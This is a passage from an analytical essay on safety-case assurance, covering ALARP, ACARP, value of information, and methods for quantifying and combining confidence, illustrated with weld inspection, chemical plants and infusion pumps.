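In *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025), some of whom work at HSE, carry out the kind of formal analysis that the York researchers thought possible in theory. They ask how much an operator should pay for further checks on a complex model before relying on it, though they do not use the name ACARP. They define model risk as the expected consequence of incorrect or unhelpful outputs, so an unreliable model poses no such risk if nobody acts on its outputs.

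Their example is the inspection of welds in structures such as pipelines and pressure vessels. Inspectors examine X-ray images, called radiographs, for cracks, porosity (small gas pockets) and lack of penetration, where the weld metal does not fill the full depth of the joint. Di Francesco and colleagues trained an image-recognition model to do the same, and it classified 231 of 246 test radiographs correctly. Its most dangerous errors were classifying two of the 64 cracked welds and seven of the 45 porous ones as "no anomaly". It correctly identified all 60 cases of lack of penetration.

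They compared three ways of working: an inspector examines every radiograph, the operator relies on the model alone, or, in a hybrid approach, an inspector examines only the radiographs in which the model detected a crack or a lack of penetration. An inspection costs £350, a repair costs between £500 and £3,000, and a failure costs about £97,500 on average. About three quarters of failures are leaks or similar minor failures costing around £50,000, and the rest are major ones, such as ruptures, that cost £240,000 on average. In the calculation, an unrepaired lack of penetration costs the full average for a failure, an unrepaired crack half of it and unrepaired porosity a tenth.

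Di Francesco and colleagues combined these costs with the test results to get an expected cost for each true condition of the weld, in pounds per radiograph:

| True condition | Inspector only | Model only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| No anomaly | 350 | 93 | 44 |
| Cracking | 1,350 | 3,156 | 3,441 |
| Porosity | 850 | 2,424 | 2,283 |
| Lack of penetration | 3,350 | 4,502 | 4,825 |

The hybrid approach is cheapest for sound welds, because it avoids most inspections and catches many of the model's false alarms. The inspector is cheapest for every type of defect, because the model occasionally misses a defect that then leads to a failure. The best choice for a project therefore depends on the share of its welds that are sound. If the three types of defect are equally common, the hybrid approach is cheaper once more than about 84.5% of welds are sound. This threshold is 82.4% if all the defects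 are porosity and 87.2% if they are all cracks.

To decide whether to test the model further, Di Francesco and colleagues calculate the value of information, the expected gain from learning something before deciding. They take the lowest expected cost the operator can achieve with present knowledge and subtract the expected cost of choosing after the new results arrive. For simplicity, they assume the results would remove all uncertainty about the model's reliability. No real test does that, so the calculated value is an upper limit on what testing is worth.

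An operator should pay no more than £5,107 for 100 radiographs of welds with lack of penetration. Radiographs of sound welds are worth nothing to the operator, even though the model is imperfect on these too, because no plausible test result would make another approach cheaper than the hybrid one. Di Francesco and colleagues conclude that an operator should concentrate testing where it could most improve a decision, which may not be where uncertainty is greatest. The York ratings don't reflect this. A deficit can be rated high because it seriously weakens an important claim, even if no finding would change what the company does.

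Di Francesco and colleagues say that model risk has reached ALARP when further checks would cost more than their benefits. This is an ordinary cost-benefit test, with a disproportion factor of 1, whereas HSE presumes in favour of the safety measure. The difference is large in their example. If we treat the inspector as the safety measure and approximate a factor of 3 by tripling the hybrid approach's extra expected cost on defective welds, the threshold for abandoning full inspection rises from 84.5% sound welds to about 94%.

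The value of £5,107 also comes from saving money, whereas the benefit of testing the pump is a lower risk to patients, because its maker would otherwise sell it untested. Di Francesco and colleagues assume that the inspectors in the weld example never make a mistake, which they call unrealistic but chose as the hardest standard for the model to meet. With a perfect inspector, no defect goes unrepaired, so more testing is valuable for welds with lack of penetration only because it might show that the model is good enough to replace the inspector. That would save money without making any weld safer. To set a limit on testing for safety, an operator would need to start from realistic inspectors, who also miss defects, and the method allows this.

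The two pump engineers differed in their prior beliefs about flaws, and the prior matters here too. The model made no errors on the 60 images with lack of penetration, yet the table includes a cost for missing that defect, because the calculation starts as if the model had already put one such image in each of its four categories, including "no anomaly". After the test, its estimated chance of missing the defect is therefore 1 in 64, or about 1.6%. At an average failure cost of £97,500, this contributes about £1,500 of the £4,502. If the model never misclassified such a weld, using it alone would cost about £3,000, less than the £3,350 for an inspector.

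Sixty successes don't prove the model is perfect. But with no misses from which to estimate a miss rate, the choice between inspector and model in that row depends on how cautious the starting assumption is. With the same assumption and costs, the model would become the cheaper choice after about 270 images without an error, 210 more than Di Francesco and colleagues had.

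## Whether doubt about safety can be counted as risk

Di Francesco and colleagues could calculate how much money further checks were worth because they counted doubt about the weld model as part of its expected cost. ACARP needs a similar step for safety because a plant owner can weigh the cost of more evidence only against some benefit. Menon and colleagues concede that more evidence raises confidence in a safety case but does not directly reduce the risk.

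The nuclear industry met this difficulty more than ten years before the York guidance. In *The Use of Computers in Safety-Critical Applications* (1997), a study group of the Advisory Committee on the Safety of Nuclear Installations distinguished the work of making software dependable from the work of demonstrating that it is dependable. The group applied ALARP to the first but placed the second "outside the ALARP arena, as currently understood", as a matter for assessors' judgement and for negotiation between the operator and the regulator.

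The Advisory Committee's group gave the example of the shutdown software at Sizewell B. The assessors, including the regulator, agreed that it was reliable enough for a claim of one failure in 1,000 demands. Others wanted to run the software on simulated demands that were statistically representative of real ones. They expected this to justify greater confidence in the same claim, not to support a claim of higher reliability. The group could find no objective principle for deciding whether the extra confidence was necessary.

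Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, report that the study, in which two of them took part, recommended "as confident as reasonably practicable" (ACARP) as a companion to ALARP. The name was therefore in print at least two years before the York researchers used it. But Bloomfield and colleagues call ACARP "a subset of ALARP" because they regard doubt about a failure rate as part of the risk. If they are right, the duty to reduce risk already covers doubt, and ACARP is only a reminder to include it.

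### The chance of harm when a claim may be wrong

Suppose the safety case for a new chemical plant claims that the nearest neighbour's yearly risk of death is no more than q. The owner has confidence c in this claim, meaning that the owner gives it a probability c of being true. If the claim is false, the risk is higher than q, but the owner is sure that it is no higher than Q. The neighbour's chance of dying in the next year is then at most

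cq + (1 − c)Q

which is the limit in each case weighted by the probability of that case.

Suppose the confidence in the claim, c, is 99%, the risk if the claim is true, q, is one in a million, and the risk if it is false, Q, is one in a thousand. The true case contributes 0.99 in a million to the total risk and the false case contributes 10 in a million, for a total of about 11 in a million, or eleven times the claimed risk. Counting the 1% doubt as risk moves the plant from the edge of HSE's broadly acceptable band into the middle band.

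The formula also shows which improvements would help most:

| What the owner achieves | Limit on the neighbour's yearly risk |
|---|---|
| Nothing further | 11.0 in a million |
| A claim ten times stricter, held with the same 99% confidence | 10.1 in a million |
| Confidence of 99.9% in the original claim | 2.0 in a million |
| Backup protection that limits Q to 1 in 10,000 | 2.0 in a million |

The stricter claim reduces the total risk very little, because most of that risk comes from the chance that the claim is wrong. Better evidence and backup protection are equally effective here, so the owner should choose whichever is cheaper. An owner who asked only how to become more confident might never consider the backup.

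Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, apply this reasoning to a newly certified aircraft. If the makers are 99% confident that a catastrophic failure will occur on no more than one flight in a billion, and the rate could be one in a thousand if they are wrong, the upper limit on the chance of such a failure on the next flight is about one in 100,000, ten thousand times the claimed figure. Bishop and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases where careful assessments were badly wrong, and complain that technical work on risk rarely takes this possibility into account.

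Their result is an upper limit that depends heavily on Q. According to Bishop and colleagues, wrong safety claims usually seem not to be very dangerously wrong, so they recommend adding fallback claims, which apply if the main claim fails. The plant's owner might argue that if the risk is above one in a million, there is still a 90% chance that it is no more than one in 100,000. The limit then falls from 11 to about 2.1 in a million, although the owner is no more confident in the main claim than before.

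### Confidence as a spread of failure rates

A single claim with a single level of confidence simplifies what an assessor believes. Bloomfield and colleagues treat that belief as a probability distribution over all possible failure rates. A more confident assessor has a narrower distribution.

They expect the distribution to be lopsided. If an assessor's best guess is 3 failures in 1,000 demands, the true rate could be lower by at most 3 in 1,000 but higher by far more. They model this with a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of high failure rates. Its mean is e^(1.5σ²) times the most likely rate, where σ measures the spread, so at σ = 1.2 the mean is almost nine times the most likely rate.

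The mean matters for the next demand because it is the assessor's overall probability of failure. The international standard IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL). For a function that rarely has to act, SIL 2 covers failure probabilities from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 per demand, and the less demanding SIL 1 covers those from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10. Even if the most likely rate is 3 in 1,000, well inside the SIL 2 band, the mean is in the SIL 1 band when the assessor is less than about 67% confident that the system is SIL 2 or better.

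Bloomfield and colleagues also asked 12 experts to judge an example system. Three gave it a very high failure rate. The other nine were about 90% confident that it was SIL 2 or better, but the mean failure rate across their beliefs was 1 in 100, on the boundary with SIL 1.

Safety assessors already allow for doubt informally by treating a system that looks like SIL 2 as SIL 1. At Sizewell B, assessors assumed a failure probability ten times higher because of doubts about how the software had been developed. Bloomfield and colleagues calculated how confident an assessor must be for such a discount to be enough in the worst case, where the system always fails if the claim is false. If x is the doubt and y the claimed probability of failure, the probability of failure is at most x + y − xy, which is the plant formula with Q = 1. To rely on a figure of 1 in 1,000, an assessor who claims 1 in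 10,000 must be 99.91% confident in that claim.

This requirement is severe. For a target of 1 in 100,000, the assessor needs more than 99.999% confidence, which Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that any real expert would express or that others would believe. The requirement becomes much easier to meet if the assessor can limit how wrong the claim might be. If the true figure is certainly no worse than 1 in 100, about 91% confidence in a claim of 1 in 10,000 is enough to rely on a figure of 1 in 1,000. Evidence for such a limit may therefore be more useful than further evidence for the claim itself, though Bloomfield and colleagues warn that the limit is harder to defend.

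The case for absorbing ACARP into ALARP follows from these calculations. The owner's estimate of risk should reflect everything the owner knows, including reasons to distrust the safety case. Doubt usually raises that estimate, because the distribution has a long tail on the dangerous side. Evidence that removes the tail lowers the estimate. The owner can therefore use Asquith's test to weigh the cost of the evidence against the reduction in estimated risk, just as for a relief valve.

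### What a test does to the estimate

The last step of that argument needs correcting. Bloomfield and colleagues keep the most likely failure rate constant while they narrow the distribution. This amounts to assuming that new evidence will confirm the assessor's best guess and rule out the bad possibilities, when a test might instead confirm the bad ones.

In the plant example, suppose now that q and Q are exact. There is a 99% chance that the neighbour's risk is 1 in a million and a 1% chance that a hidden flaw makes it 1,000 in a million. A test would reveal the flaw, if it exists, nine times out of ten, and would never give a false alarm.

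| Result | Chance of this result | Estimated risk afterwards, if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| The test finds no flaw | 99.1% | 2.0 in a million |
| The test finds a flaw | 0.9% | 1,000 in a million |

A favourable result reduces the estimate by more than four fifths, although the plant has not changed. But the average of the two possible estimates after the test, weighted by their probabilities, is 11 in a million, the same as before the test. The average stays the same for every test. If the owner could expect a test to lower the estimate on average, the present estimate would already be too high, and the owner should lower it without testing.

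The benefit comes from the owner repairing the flaw in the 0.9% of cases where the test finds one. If the repair lowers the risk to 1 in a million, the average risk after testing is about 2 in a million instead of 11. This reduction of 9 in a million is calculated by the same multiplication as the value of testing the infusion pump.

This gain is an example of the value of information, which Di Francesco and colleagues calculated for the weld radiographs. In symbols, it is

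V = L₀ − E(L₁)

where L₀ is the lowest expected loss with present knowledge, L₁ the lowest once a result is known, and E the average over all possible results. V is never negative, before the cost of the test, because a decision-maker who dislikes a result can always ignore it and act as they would have done anyway.

This repairs the argument for treating evidence as a safety measure. The measure is the test together with a commitment to act on the result, and its expected reduction of risk is included in the weighing. The same applies to the inspections in HSE's example.

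However, the value of information includes more than the benefit counted under ALARP. Suppose the owner is running the plant at half pressure because of doubts about the software, and would move to full pressure after a successful test. The test could be very valuable because the plant would produce more, but the neighbours would probably face a higher risk than at half pressure. Under ALARP, the benefit is the reduction in risk, so the owner has no duty to run this test, whatever its commercial value.

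Operating experience also changes the estimate, but people bear the risk while the evidence accumulates. Bishop and colleagues consider an assessor who is 80% confident that a system fails no more than once in 100,000 demands. After 1,000 demands without an accident, the assessor can put the chance of failure at the next demand at no more than about one in 10,000. This limit approaches one in 100,000 only as the number of safe demands grows indefinitely.

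The method that Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues set out in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (2011) has to revise the worst case as experience grows. A system that failed on half its demands would not get through 1,000 demands without failing, so that possibility soon stops mattering. After 1,000 demands without a failure, the worst remaining possibility is a failure rate of about 1 in 1,000, which is low enough to have escaped notice but high enough to do harm. Operators can learn faster if they also record near misses. They can limit the harm in the meantime by starting with a few systems, which Bishop and colleagues note is already the practice in cautious industries.

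### Two risks with the same average

An old plant has long and reliable records showing a yearly risk to the nearest neighbour of 11 in a million. The new plant has the same average risk. If only the average matters, both owners should spend the same amount to remove the risk entirely.

The owners of the two plants should not spend the same on tests. The risk at the old plant is already known, so only a change to the plant or its operation can reduce it. At the new plant, a test could find a flaw that the owner could then repair, which would remove most of the average risk. The owners cannot see this difference from the single figure of 11 in a million, but anyone who kept the full calculation could.

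The bands of tolerability create a harder problem. The estimate of 11 in a million is well below HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, but there is a 1% chance that the new plant is exposing its neighbours to ten times that limit. The old plant is almost certainly within the limit.

Johnson, Gheraibia and Kelly (2020), in *Independent Co-Assurance using the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF)*, draw this distinction on the usual ALARP diagram. (Kelly also co-wrote the York overview.) They mark the estimated risk and place a window of uncertainty beside it, similar to a statistical confidence interval. The window is wider if the analysts lack skill, the process lacks rigour or the tools have limits. Safety engineers are concerned with the top of the window, which can reach into the unacceptable region even when the estimate is well below it.

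Johnson and colleagues use the diagram to separate two problems that cyberattacks create for safety cases. An analyst may make the estimate far too low by leaving out a determined attacker. Or the estimate may be reasonable but very uncertain, for example because the analyst has too little training in security. They find that most technical methods try to improve the estimate and neglect other influences on confidence in it. Better modelling of attackers could correct the low estimate, but a poorly trained analyst might misuse the better model too.

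The two plants also differ in how their accidents would be distributed. If 10,000 people lived beside plants of the old design and another 10,000 beside plants of the new one, with the risks given above, each design would cause an average of 0.11 deaths a year. With the old design, that means about one death every nine years. With the new one, there is a 99% chance of about one death a century and a 1% chance of about ten a year until someone finds the flaw. Because the new plants share a design, a flaw would raise the risk to everyone living beside them at once. HSE gives extra weight to consequences when a hazard could cause severe harm or affect future generations, so it has reason to treat the two designs differently.

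Supporters of the single approach can reply that the window of uncertainty is part of a probability distribution. An owner who reports the whole distribution instead of its average records both the 1% and the 1 in 1,000. In this sense, doubt and risk can be measured on one scale. But the owner still needs a rule for how large a chance of intolerable risk is acceptable, and neither the average nor the test of gross disproportion provides one. ACARP does raise this question with its band of intolerable deficits, but provides no answer.

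Some of the people who developed the probabilistic approach now use it alongside other approaches. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, assess confidence from four perspectives: whether the argument is logically sound, what probability it supports, how well it stands up to challenges, and which risks remain.

### Hazards that nobody has thought of

All these calculations need a probability that the claim is wrong. HSE distinguishes uncertainty, where people know what could cause harm but cannot say precisely how likely or how severe it is, from ignorance, where they are unaware of something that matters. For example, engineers may be uncertain how fast a crack in a pressure vessel's wall will grow, because several models fit the available data. But if nobody knows that a certain cleaning fluid makes the steel brittle, no model includes the fluid or a probability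 for its effect.

One answer is that 1 − c is the chance that the claim is false for any reason, including reasons nobody has imagined, so it does not have to be a sum over listed causes. Bishop and colleagues suggest that companies and regulators study how often past safety claims have been wrong, and by how much. If 2 of 100 comparable claims had failed, an owner would need a good reason to claim much more than 98% confidence, even without a specific doubt.

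This works only where comparable claims have known outcomes. An owner without such a record must rely on judgement, which tends to miss the same things as the safety case. Graydon, in *Uncertainty and Confidence in Safety Logic*, discusses a method that measures confidence by the share of identified doubts that engineers have resolved. If they have resolved nine out of ten, the score is high even if there is an eleventh that nobody has identified. Graydon warns that experts' estimates of the actual probability may also be too high when a doubt has been missed.

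An overall allowance for the unknown also gives the owner little help in deciding what to do. It can raise the estimated risk from 1 in a million to 11 in a million, but the owner needs a separate probability for each deficit to decide whether to spend the next £50,000 on testing the software or examining the steel. The allowance is more useful as a reason to add backup protection that works whatever has gone wrong. Bishop and colleagues recommend layers of defence for this purpose, since a later layer can limit the harm if too much was claimed for the first.

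The law may also cover less doubt than the formula does. HSE would not normally require a duty holder to consider risks from events that are not reasonably foreseeable. The collapse of a well-built and well-maintained building is not reasonably foreseeable unless there are warning signs such as cracked walls. A severe earthquake is an exception for sites such as large chemical plants, because the consequences could be so great. A hazard that no competent person could have foreseen would add to the neighbour's true risk, but the owner might have no duty to reduce it. The claim that ALARP already covers doubt is therefore too strong for doubt about such hazards.

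HSE recommends dealing with ignorance by involving people from many disciplines and interests, and by being open early enough for others to suggest alternatives. This is a way to search for unknown hazards, and it has no obvious place in a calculation that starts from known ones. ACARP is more than a reminder to search, because it requires evidence of the search.

### Precaution when there are no good figures

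When a risk is neither well measured nor completely unknown, HSE replaces missing figures with cautious assumptions. If the likelihood of an event is very uncertain, HSE assumes that the event will happen and concentrates on the consequences. If the consequences are very uncertain, it assigns assumed consequences to the hazard. For example, HSE can assume that a chemical suspected of causing cancer does cause it, and require strict controls.

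For the plant, this could mean assuming that the software will fail when pressure swings quickly, then asking whether anything else would protect the neighbours. The owner then doesn't need to decide whether the chance of a flaw is 1% or 5%. HSE also does not treat a lack of evidence of risk as evidence that there is no risk, though it accepts that a thorough search that keeps finding nothing may indicate safety. If the owner has never tested the software with fast swings, the fact that they have never seen it fail in them does not count as evidence of safety.

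Precaution needs limits, because people can imagine almost any disaster. HSE invokes the precautionary principle only when two conditions are met. There must be good reason, based on evidence or a plausible account of the cause, to believe that serious harm might occur, even if the chance is remote. The information must also be too uncertain for an ordinary assessment. These conditions would cover fast pressure swings, which could cause harm in an obvious way, but not a hazard that nobody has thought of.

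The precautionary principle has weaker and stronger versions. HSE quotes the version from the 1992 Rio conference on the environment, under which lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. *Precautionary Principles*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contrasts this with the 1998 Wingspread statement, which places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. ALARP resembles the Wingspread version in this respect.

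That burden may already allow for some doubt. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* says HSE's framework is biased towards health and safety to take account of uncertainty. If the disproportion factor is part of that bias, an owner who also adds doubt to the estimated risk counts that doubt twice. For the plant, adding doubt raises the estimate elevenfold. With a disproportion factor of 10, the owner could then refuse a safety measure only if it cost more than 110 times the benefit calculated from the original claim.

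A disproportion factor is a crude allowance for doubt, because it rises with the size of the estimated risk rather than with the weakness of the evidence. Adding doubt to the estimate distinguishes a well-documented risk from a guess. A regulator that did this could reasonably use a smaller factor, provided it had another reason for whatever factor it kept.

### The saving from not looking

The owner of a plant may have a financial reason not to know about its flaws. A test costs money, and if it finds a flaw, the owner must pay for a repair or close the plant. The rule that information never has negative value assumes that one person makes the decision and bears all the losses, but the neighbours would suffer most of the harm from an unrepaired flaw.

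Counting doubt as risk is meant to stop an owner from benefiting from ignorance. Under ALARP, the owner must weigh harm to the neighbours as a loss, and the contribution from doubt, (1 − c)Q, stays in the estimate until evidence or a design change reduces it. The owner must therefore start from a risk of 11 in a million, rather than the claimed 1 in a million, and justify not reducing it.

The advantage returns if the owner can choose c. Suppose the owner claims 99.99% confidence instead of 99%, without any new evidence. The estimated risk falls from 11 to about 1.1 in a million, and the expected benefit of the test falls from 9 to 0.09 in a million. Overconfidence makes the test look a hundred times less worthwhile, and without the test the owner is less likely to discover the mistake.

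HSE's precautionary assumptions work against this because they make doubt cost the owner money. If the owner must assume that the software will fail, and therefore run at low pressure or install more protection, a successful test can save money by justifying lighter controls. This gives the owner a commercial reason to investigate, including possibilities that a more optimistic estimate would have dismissed.

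## Whether deficits can be measured and judged one at a time

An owner who claims more confidence than the evidence supports can avoid paying for a test. ACARP therefore works only if other people can check the claim, which requires competent assessors to reach similar views of how much the same deficit matters. There is little evidence that they do. The criterion also assumes that a safety case is acceptable if each of its deficits is acceptable, which is false in some common situations.

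### Five ways to describe confidence

In 2013, Graydon assessed five ways to describe confidence in a safety claim:

| Description | How it works | Graydon's main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Safety integrity levels | Grade how dependable a function must be, and so how rigorously engineers must develop it | Evidence that deserves a level in one system may not deserve it in another |
| Probability distribution of failure rates | Narrows as evidence accumulates | For critical software, most of the inputs are expert opinion |
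| Bayesian belief network | Software calculates the probability of the main claim from probabilities that experts give to the evidence | The inputs are again opinion, and several plausible networks could fit the same system |
| Safety assurance levels | Grade each claim in the argument, for example from 1 to 4 | There is no agreed scale and no evidence for the rules that combine grades |
| Baconian probability | Counts resolved doubts, such as three out of four | The count means little unless we know what the doubts were and how hard people looked for others |

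Graydon compared these five with ten requirements that arise from five uses, such as judging a safety case or reusing a component in an unfamiliar system. None of them met the requirements of every use. ACARP depends on the three requirements for judging a safety case: assessors must be able to tell how much confidence a piece of evidence justifies, how doubt about a detailed claim affects the main claim, and whether the resulting confidence is enough, given the harm if they are wrong.

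Graydon had heard anecdotes about safety experts disagreeing and companies shopping for lenient assessors, but knew of no proper study. Graydon therefore proposed an experiment in which researchers would randomly divide volunteer experts into two groups, give them all the same certification evidence and ask how confident they were in the main safety claim. One group would use a Bayesian network and the other a simple set of grades, like traffic lights. The researchers would then compare how closely the members of each group agreed. Disagreement would show that at least some experts were wrong, though agreement wouldn't prove them right. Graydon would also ask the experts how much they trusted their own estimates, in case the network made them overconfident.

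*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) reports a small comparison of this kind from computer security, in which two assessors scored 30 examples of security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same score in 18 cases and differed by one level in 11 of the other 12. They disagreed mostly where documents described a control but the assessors had nothing to inspect that showed it in operation.

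A difference of one level may be tolerable for that purpose, but under ACARP it could determine whether a company may consider cost at all. The two assessors settled ambiguous cases by taking the lower score. Assessors of deficits could similarly choose the more serious band, though the company would then pay for more evidence whenever the assessors disagreed.

### Testing the methods that calculate confidence

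In the 2016 NASA study *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway examined 12 techniques that calculate confidence in a safety argument from judgements about its parts. Five use Bayesian networks and one takes weighted averages. The other six use Dempster–Shafer theory or related approaches, which distinguish a lack of evidence for a claim from evidence against it.

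Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce the example that each technique's inventors had published, then altered it to see whether the technique would give an implausible answer. They succeeded for nine of the 12 techniques. Two of the other three had no example they could reproduce, and the third's example was not suited to such changes.

In six of the techniques, good evidence for some claims could hide missing or unfavourable evidence for others. One example is an argument that a system is safe because engineers have dealt with each of its 21 hazards. When Graydon and Holloway changed the evidence about one hazard from strongly favourable to strongly unfavourable, the calculated support for the main claim fell only from 0.80 to 0.77. They then redescribed 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it. The support fell to 0.08, and the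 technique now rejected the argument.

Another technique takes account of how confident engineers are that they have found every hazard. Lowering that confidence from 99.9% to 0.1% reduced the resulting confidence that the system was safe only from 90% to 86%. A third technique is scored on whether there is information about the competence of the people who compiled the list of hazards, so two engineers with a well-documented history of incompetence could get a high score.

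The York method requires engineers to estimate how much a deficit could undermine the whole safety case, though it does not require any of these formulas. An engineer who used the first technique for that estimate might have dismissed the unfavourable evidence about one hazard as a deficit of only 0.03.

A technique that fails in odd cases like these could still beat unaided expert judgement on average. Graydon and Holloway say that only controlled experiments or historical studies could establish this, and they found hardly any. In one experiment, 31 master's students assessed the same arguments twice on a five-point scale, and their second answers typically differed from their first by between 0.6 and 1 point. If individuals' ratings vary this much, one engineer's rating is a weak basis for deciding which band a deficit belongs in, although experienced assessors might be more consistent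 than students.

Graydon and Holloway suggest testing whether different people get similar results with a technique, whether it gives similar results for different but equally good arguments about the same system, and whether systems that score highly have fewer accidents. The last test would be the most informative but the hardest to carry out, because accidents are rare and most safety cases are confidential.

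Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, present a newer method and show that these counterexamples do not affect it. They calculate probabilities only after checking that the argument is logically sound, and recommend using the results to weigh the cost of evidence against confidence, as ACARP requires. They also warn that words can mislead as much as numbers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials interpreted a "fair chance" of success differently. But they acknowledge that before the Challenger disaster, NASA's managers relied on poor numerical estimates while engineers had serious concerns that they had not expressed as numbers.

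Avoiding the known counterexamples is an improvement, but it does not replace the experiments that Graydon and Holloway called for. The new method still starts from experts' subjective probabilities, so two assessors who disagree about the evidence will get different results.

### What practitioners do

Most people who write safety cases do not use such calculations. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) reports interviews with 19 people who had worked on assurance cases for real systems, in industries including cars, defence, rail and nuclear power. They had an average of 16 years' experience in assurance. Two analysts independently labelled the topics in each transcript and then discussed their differences.

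All 19 participants relied on review by colleagues or independent experts. Twelve had looked for defeaters (reasons an argument might be wrong), and nine had used checklists. Only two had applied a quantitative method to a real system. Thirteen viewed quantitative methods negatively and one viewed them positively.

One participant's company had produced a safety case for each release of its product, but when it first searched systematically for defeaters, it found about 25 problems it had not seen before, around a dozen of which were hard to fix. People may therefore be good at finding deficits even if they cannot rate them consistently. However, participants did not know when to stop searching.

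The participants also named barriers to assessing confidence. The most common was extra work, which 13 mentioned, followed by inadequate guidance (12), difficulty interpreting the results (10) and subjectivity (9). One participant asked what to do when two people enter different numbers: "who do we trust?" The extra work can be considerable. One quantitative method needs three or four numbers for each element of the argument, so assessors would have to supply 1,500 to 2,000 numbers for a large safety case with about 500 elements.

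Interpreting calculated confidence is a particular problem for ACARP. Diemert and colleagues ask whether a confidence of 0.82, or of 0.87, would be enough to put a system into use. Only six participants had used an assessment of confidence to support such a decision, while 14 had used one to communicate with managers, customers or other stakeholders.

The participants came from the researchers' professional networks, so the proportions may not hold for the whole profession. Diemert (2026), in *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*, adds that the first 11 interviews raised 90% of the topics and that no new topic appeared after the eighteenth. More interviews of the same kind would probably have added few topics, but they could have changed how common each opinion appeared.

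Diemert responds to the complaint about extra work by proposing that the effort of assessing confidence should itself be as low as reasonably practicable. This is sensible for ACARP too. If a missing test costs £500 and two engineers would need a week to agree on how much it matters, the company should run the test.

### When a ranking is enough

A defender of ACARP could say that engineers only need to rank deficits, which is easier than measuring them. The engineers who put the chance of a flaw in the infusion pump's untested modes at 1% and 5% might still agree that these modes matter more than a missing signature on a review record. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* proposes ranking doubts about AI systems by how far each could reduce confidence or undermine the argument's logic, how likely it is to prove justified, and how much effort it would take to resolve.

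A ranking is enough if the company has a fixed budget and all its deficits cost about the same to close. Its engineers can start with the most serious and continue until the money runs out. A ranking also lets the company extend an accepted decision about one deficit to others. If the company has agreed that it must spend £50,000 to close one deficit, it should also close any deficit that is more serious and costs less to close. If it has justified leaving a deficit that would cost £20,000 to close, it can also leave any that is less serious and would cost more.

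But suppose deficit A is more serious than deficit B, and closing A costs £60,000 while closing B costs £10,000. If A is twice as serious, the company gets more for its money by closing B first. If A is ten times as serious, it should start with A. A ranks above B in both cases, so the company needs at least a rough idea of how many times more serious A is. To decide whether to close either deficit at all, it needs absolute figures, as for the pump's untested modes.

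The company also cannot tell from a ranking whether three moderate deficits together are worse than one serious one. This matters because the company will put the pump into use with all its remaining deficits.

### Why ALARP may not hold for the whole

Engineers face the same problem with hazards. Menon, Bloomfield and Clement (2013), in *Interpreting ALARP*, examined safety cases from several industries and found a common argument: the risk from the system is ALARP because the risk from each hazard is ALARP. The writers of these cases typically gave no reason for this step, which is valid only if

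ALARP(X + Y + …) = ALARP(X) + ALARP(Y) + …

This semi-formal equation means that judging the hazards together gives the same answer as judging them separately. Menon, Bloomfield and Clement list several situations in which the answers differ. The list of hazards may be incomplete, or one cause may contribute to several hazards. A measure against one hazard can also worsen another, as when protecting a submarine against fire increases the risk of drowning.

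Two further situations involve a shared resource. A static analysis tool, which checks software without running it, might cost too much for the risk it removes from one system but be worth buying for several. An operator's attention may protect against several hazards, but if they occur together, the operator may be unable to deal with any of them properly.

Menon, Bloomfield and Clement avoid the problem by comparing whole designs. They define a design as ALARP if no safer alternative either costs less or costs more by an amount proportionate to the reduction in risk. They count the cost of a shared tool once and its benefits wherever they occur.

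### From hazards to deficits

Menon, Bloomfield and Clement make this argument about hazards. Applying it to deficits is an inference, but a natural one, because the York method treats deficits the same way, judging each separately and weighing it against a cost.

The cost rule can be applied to one deficit at a time when costs and benefits simply add up. Suppose a company has 20 unrelated deficits, each with an expected loss of £1,000 and each costing £12,000 to close. Closing any one of them costs 12 times the benefit. Closing all 20 costs £240,000 and avoids an expected loss of £20,000, which is the same ratio. So if the company is justified in refusing to close each deficit separately, it is justified in refusing to close all of them under the same disproportion factor.

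Deficits that each fall in the negligible band may not be negligible together. A company might reasonably call a loss of £1,000 negligible, but not a total loss of £20,000. The larger total could also require a higher disproportion factor, because HSE's factors rise with the risk.

Small doubts can also add up to a large doubt about the main claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* considers part of an argument that depends on seven components all being true. To be 95% confident in that part, an assessor needs about 99.3% confidence in each component, because seven doubts of 0.7% add up to 4.9%. With 20 components and the same doubt about each, the total doubt could reach 14%.

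Bloomfield and Rushby explain that this sum is an upper limit on the doubt, however the components are related. They used to recommend using it but now do so only for some kinds of argument, because it treats every component as another way for the argument to fail. But if testing and static analysis independently support the same claim, having both should increase confidence. Engineers therefore need to know how deficits are related before adding them up. They also need to know how many there are, since hundreds of minor warnings from an analysis tool are more worrying than a few dozen.

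The choice of estimate also matters. Menon, Bloomfield and Clement report no consensus on whether ALARP should use the expected risk or a worst-case estimate when the risk is uncertain. Expected losses can be added directly. Adding the worst case for every deficit assumes that all the worst cases occur together, which is usually too pessimistic unless the deficits have a common cause.

### Ten deficits that share a clock

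A common cause can matter a great deal. Suppose the software in an infusion pump has ten checks, each of which can stop an overdose on its own. One monitors the flow, and another monitors the total dose in an hour. The company has not tested any of them with a low battery, so its engineers record ten deficits.

Each deficit looks negligible when considered alone. If one check fails, nine others can still stop the overdose. If each check had a 1% chance of failing at low battery, independently of the rest, the chance of all ten failing would be 0.01¹⁰, or one in 100 billion billion.

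But all ten checks use the same clock, and each is reliable at low battery only if the clock keeps good time. Suppose there is a 1% chance that it runs slow enough to disable them all. If the expected loss in that case is £800,000, as for the earlier pump, the ten deficits together have an expected loss of £8,000. A £4,000 test that would certainly reveal a slow clock would be worth running even with a disproportion factor of 1.

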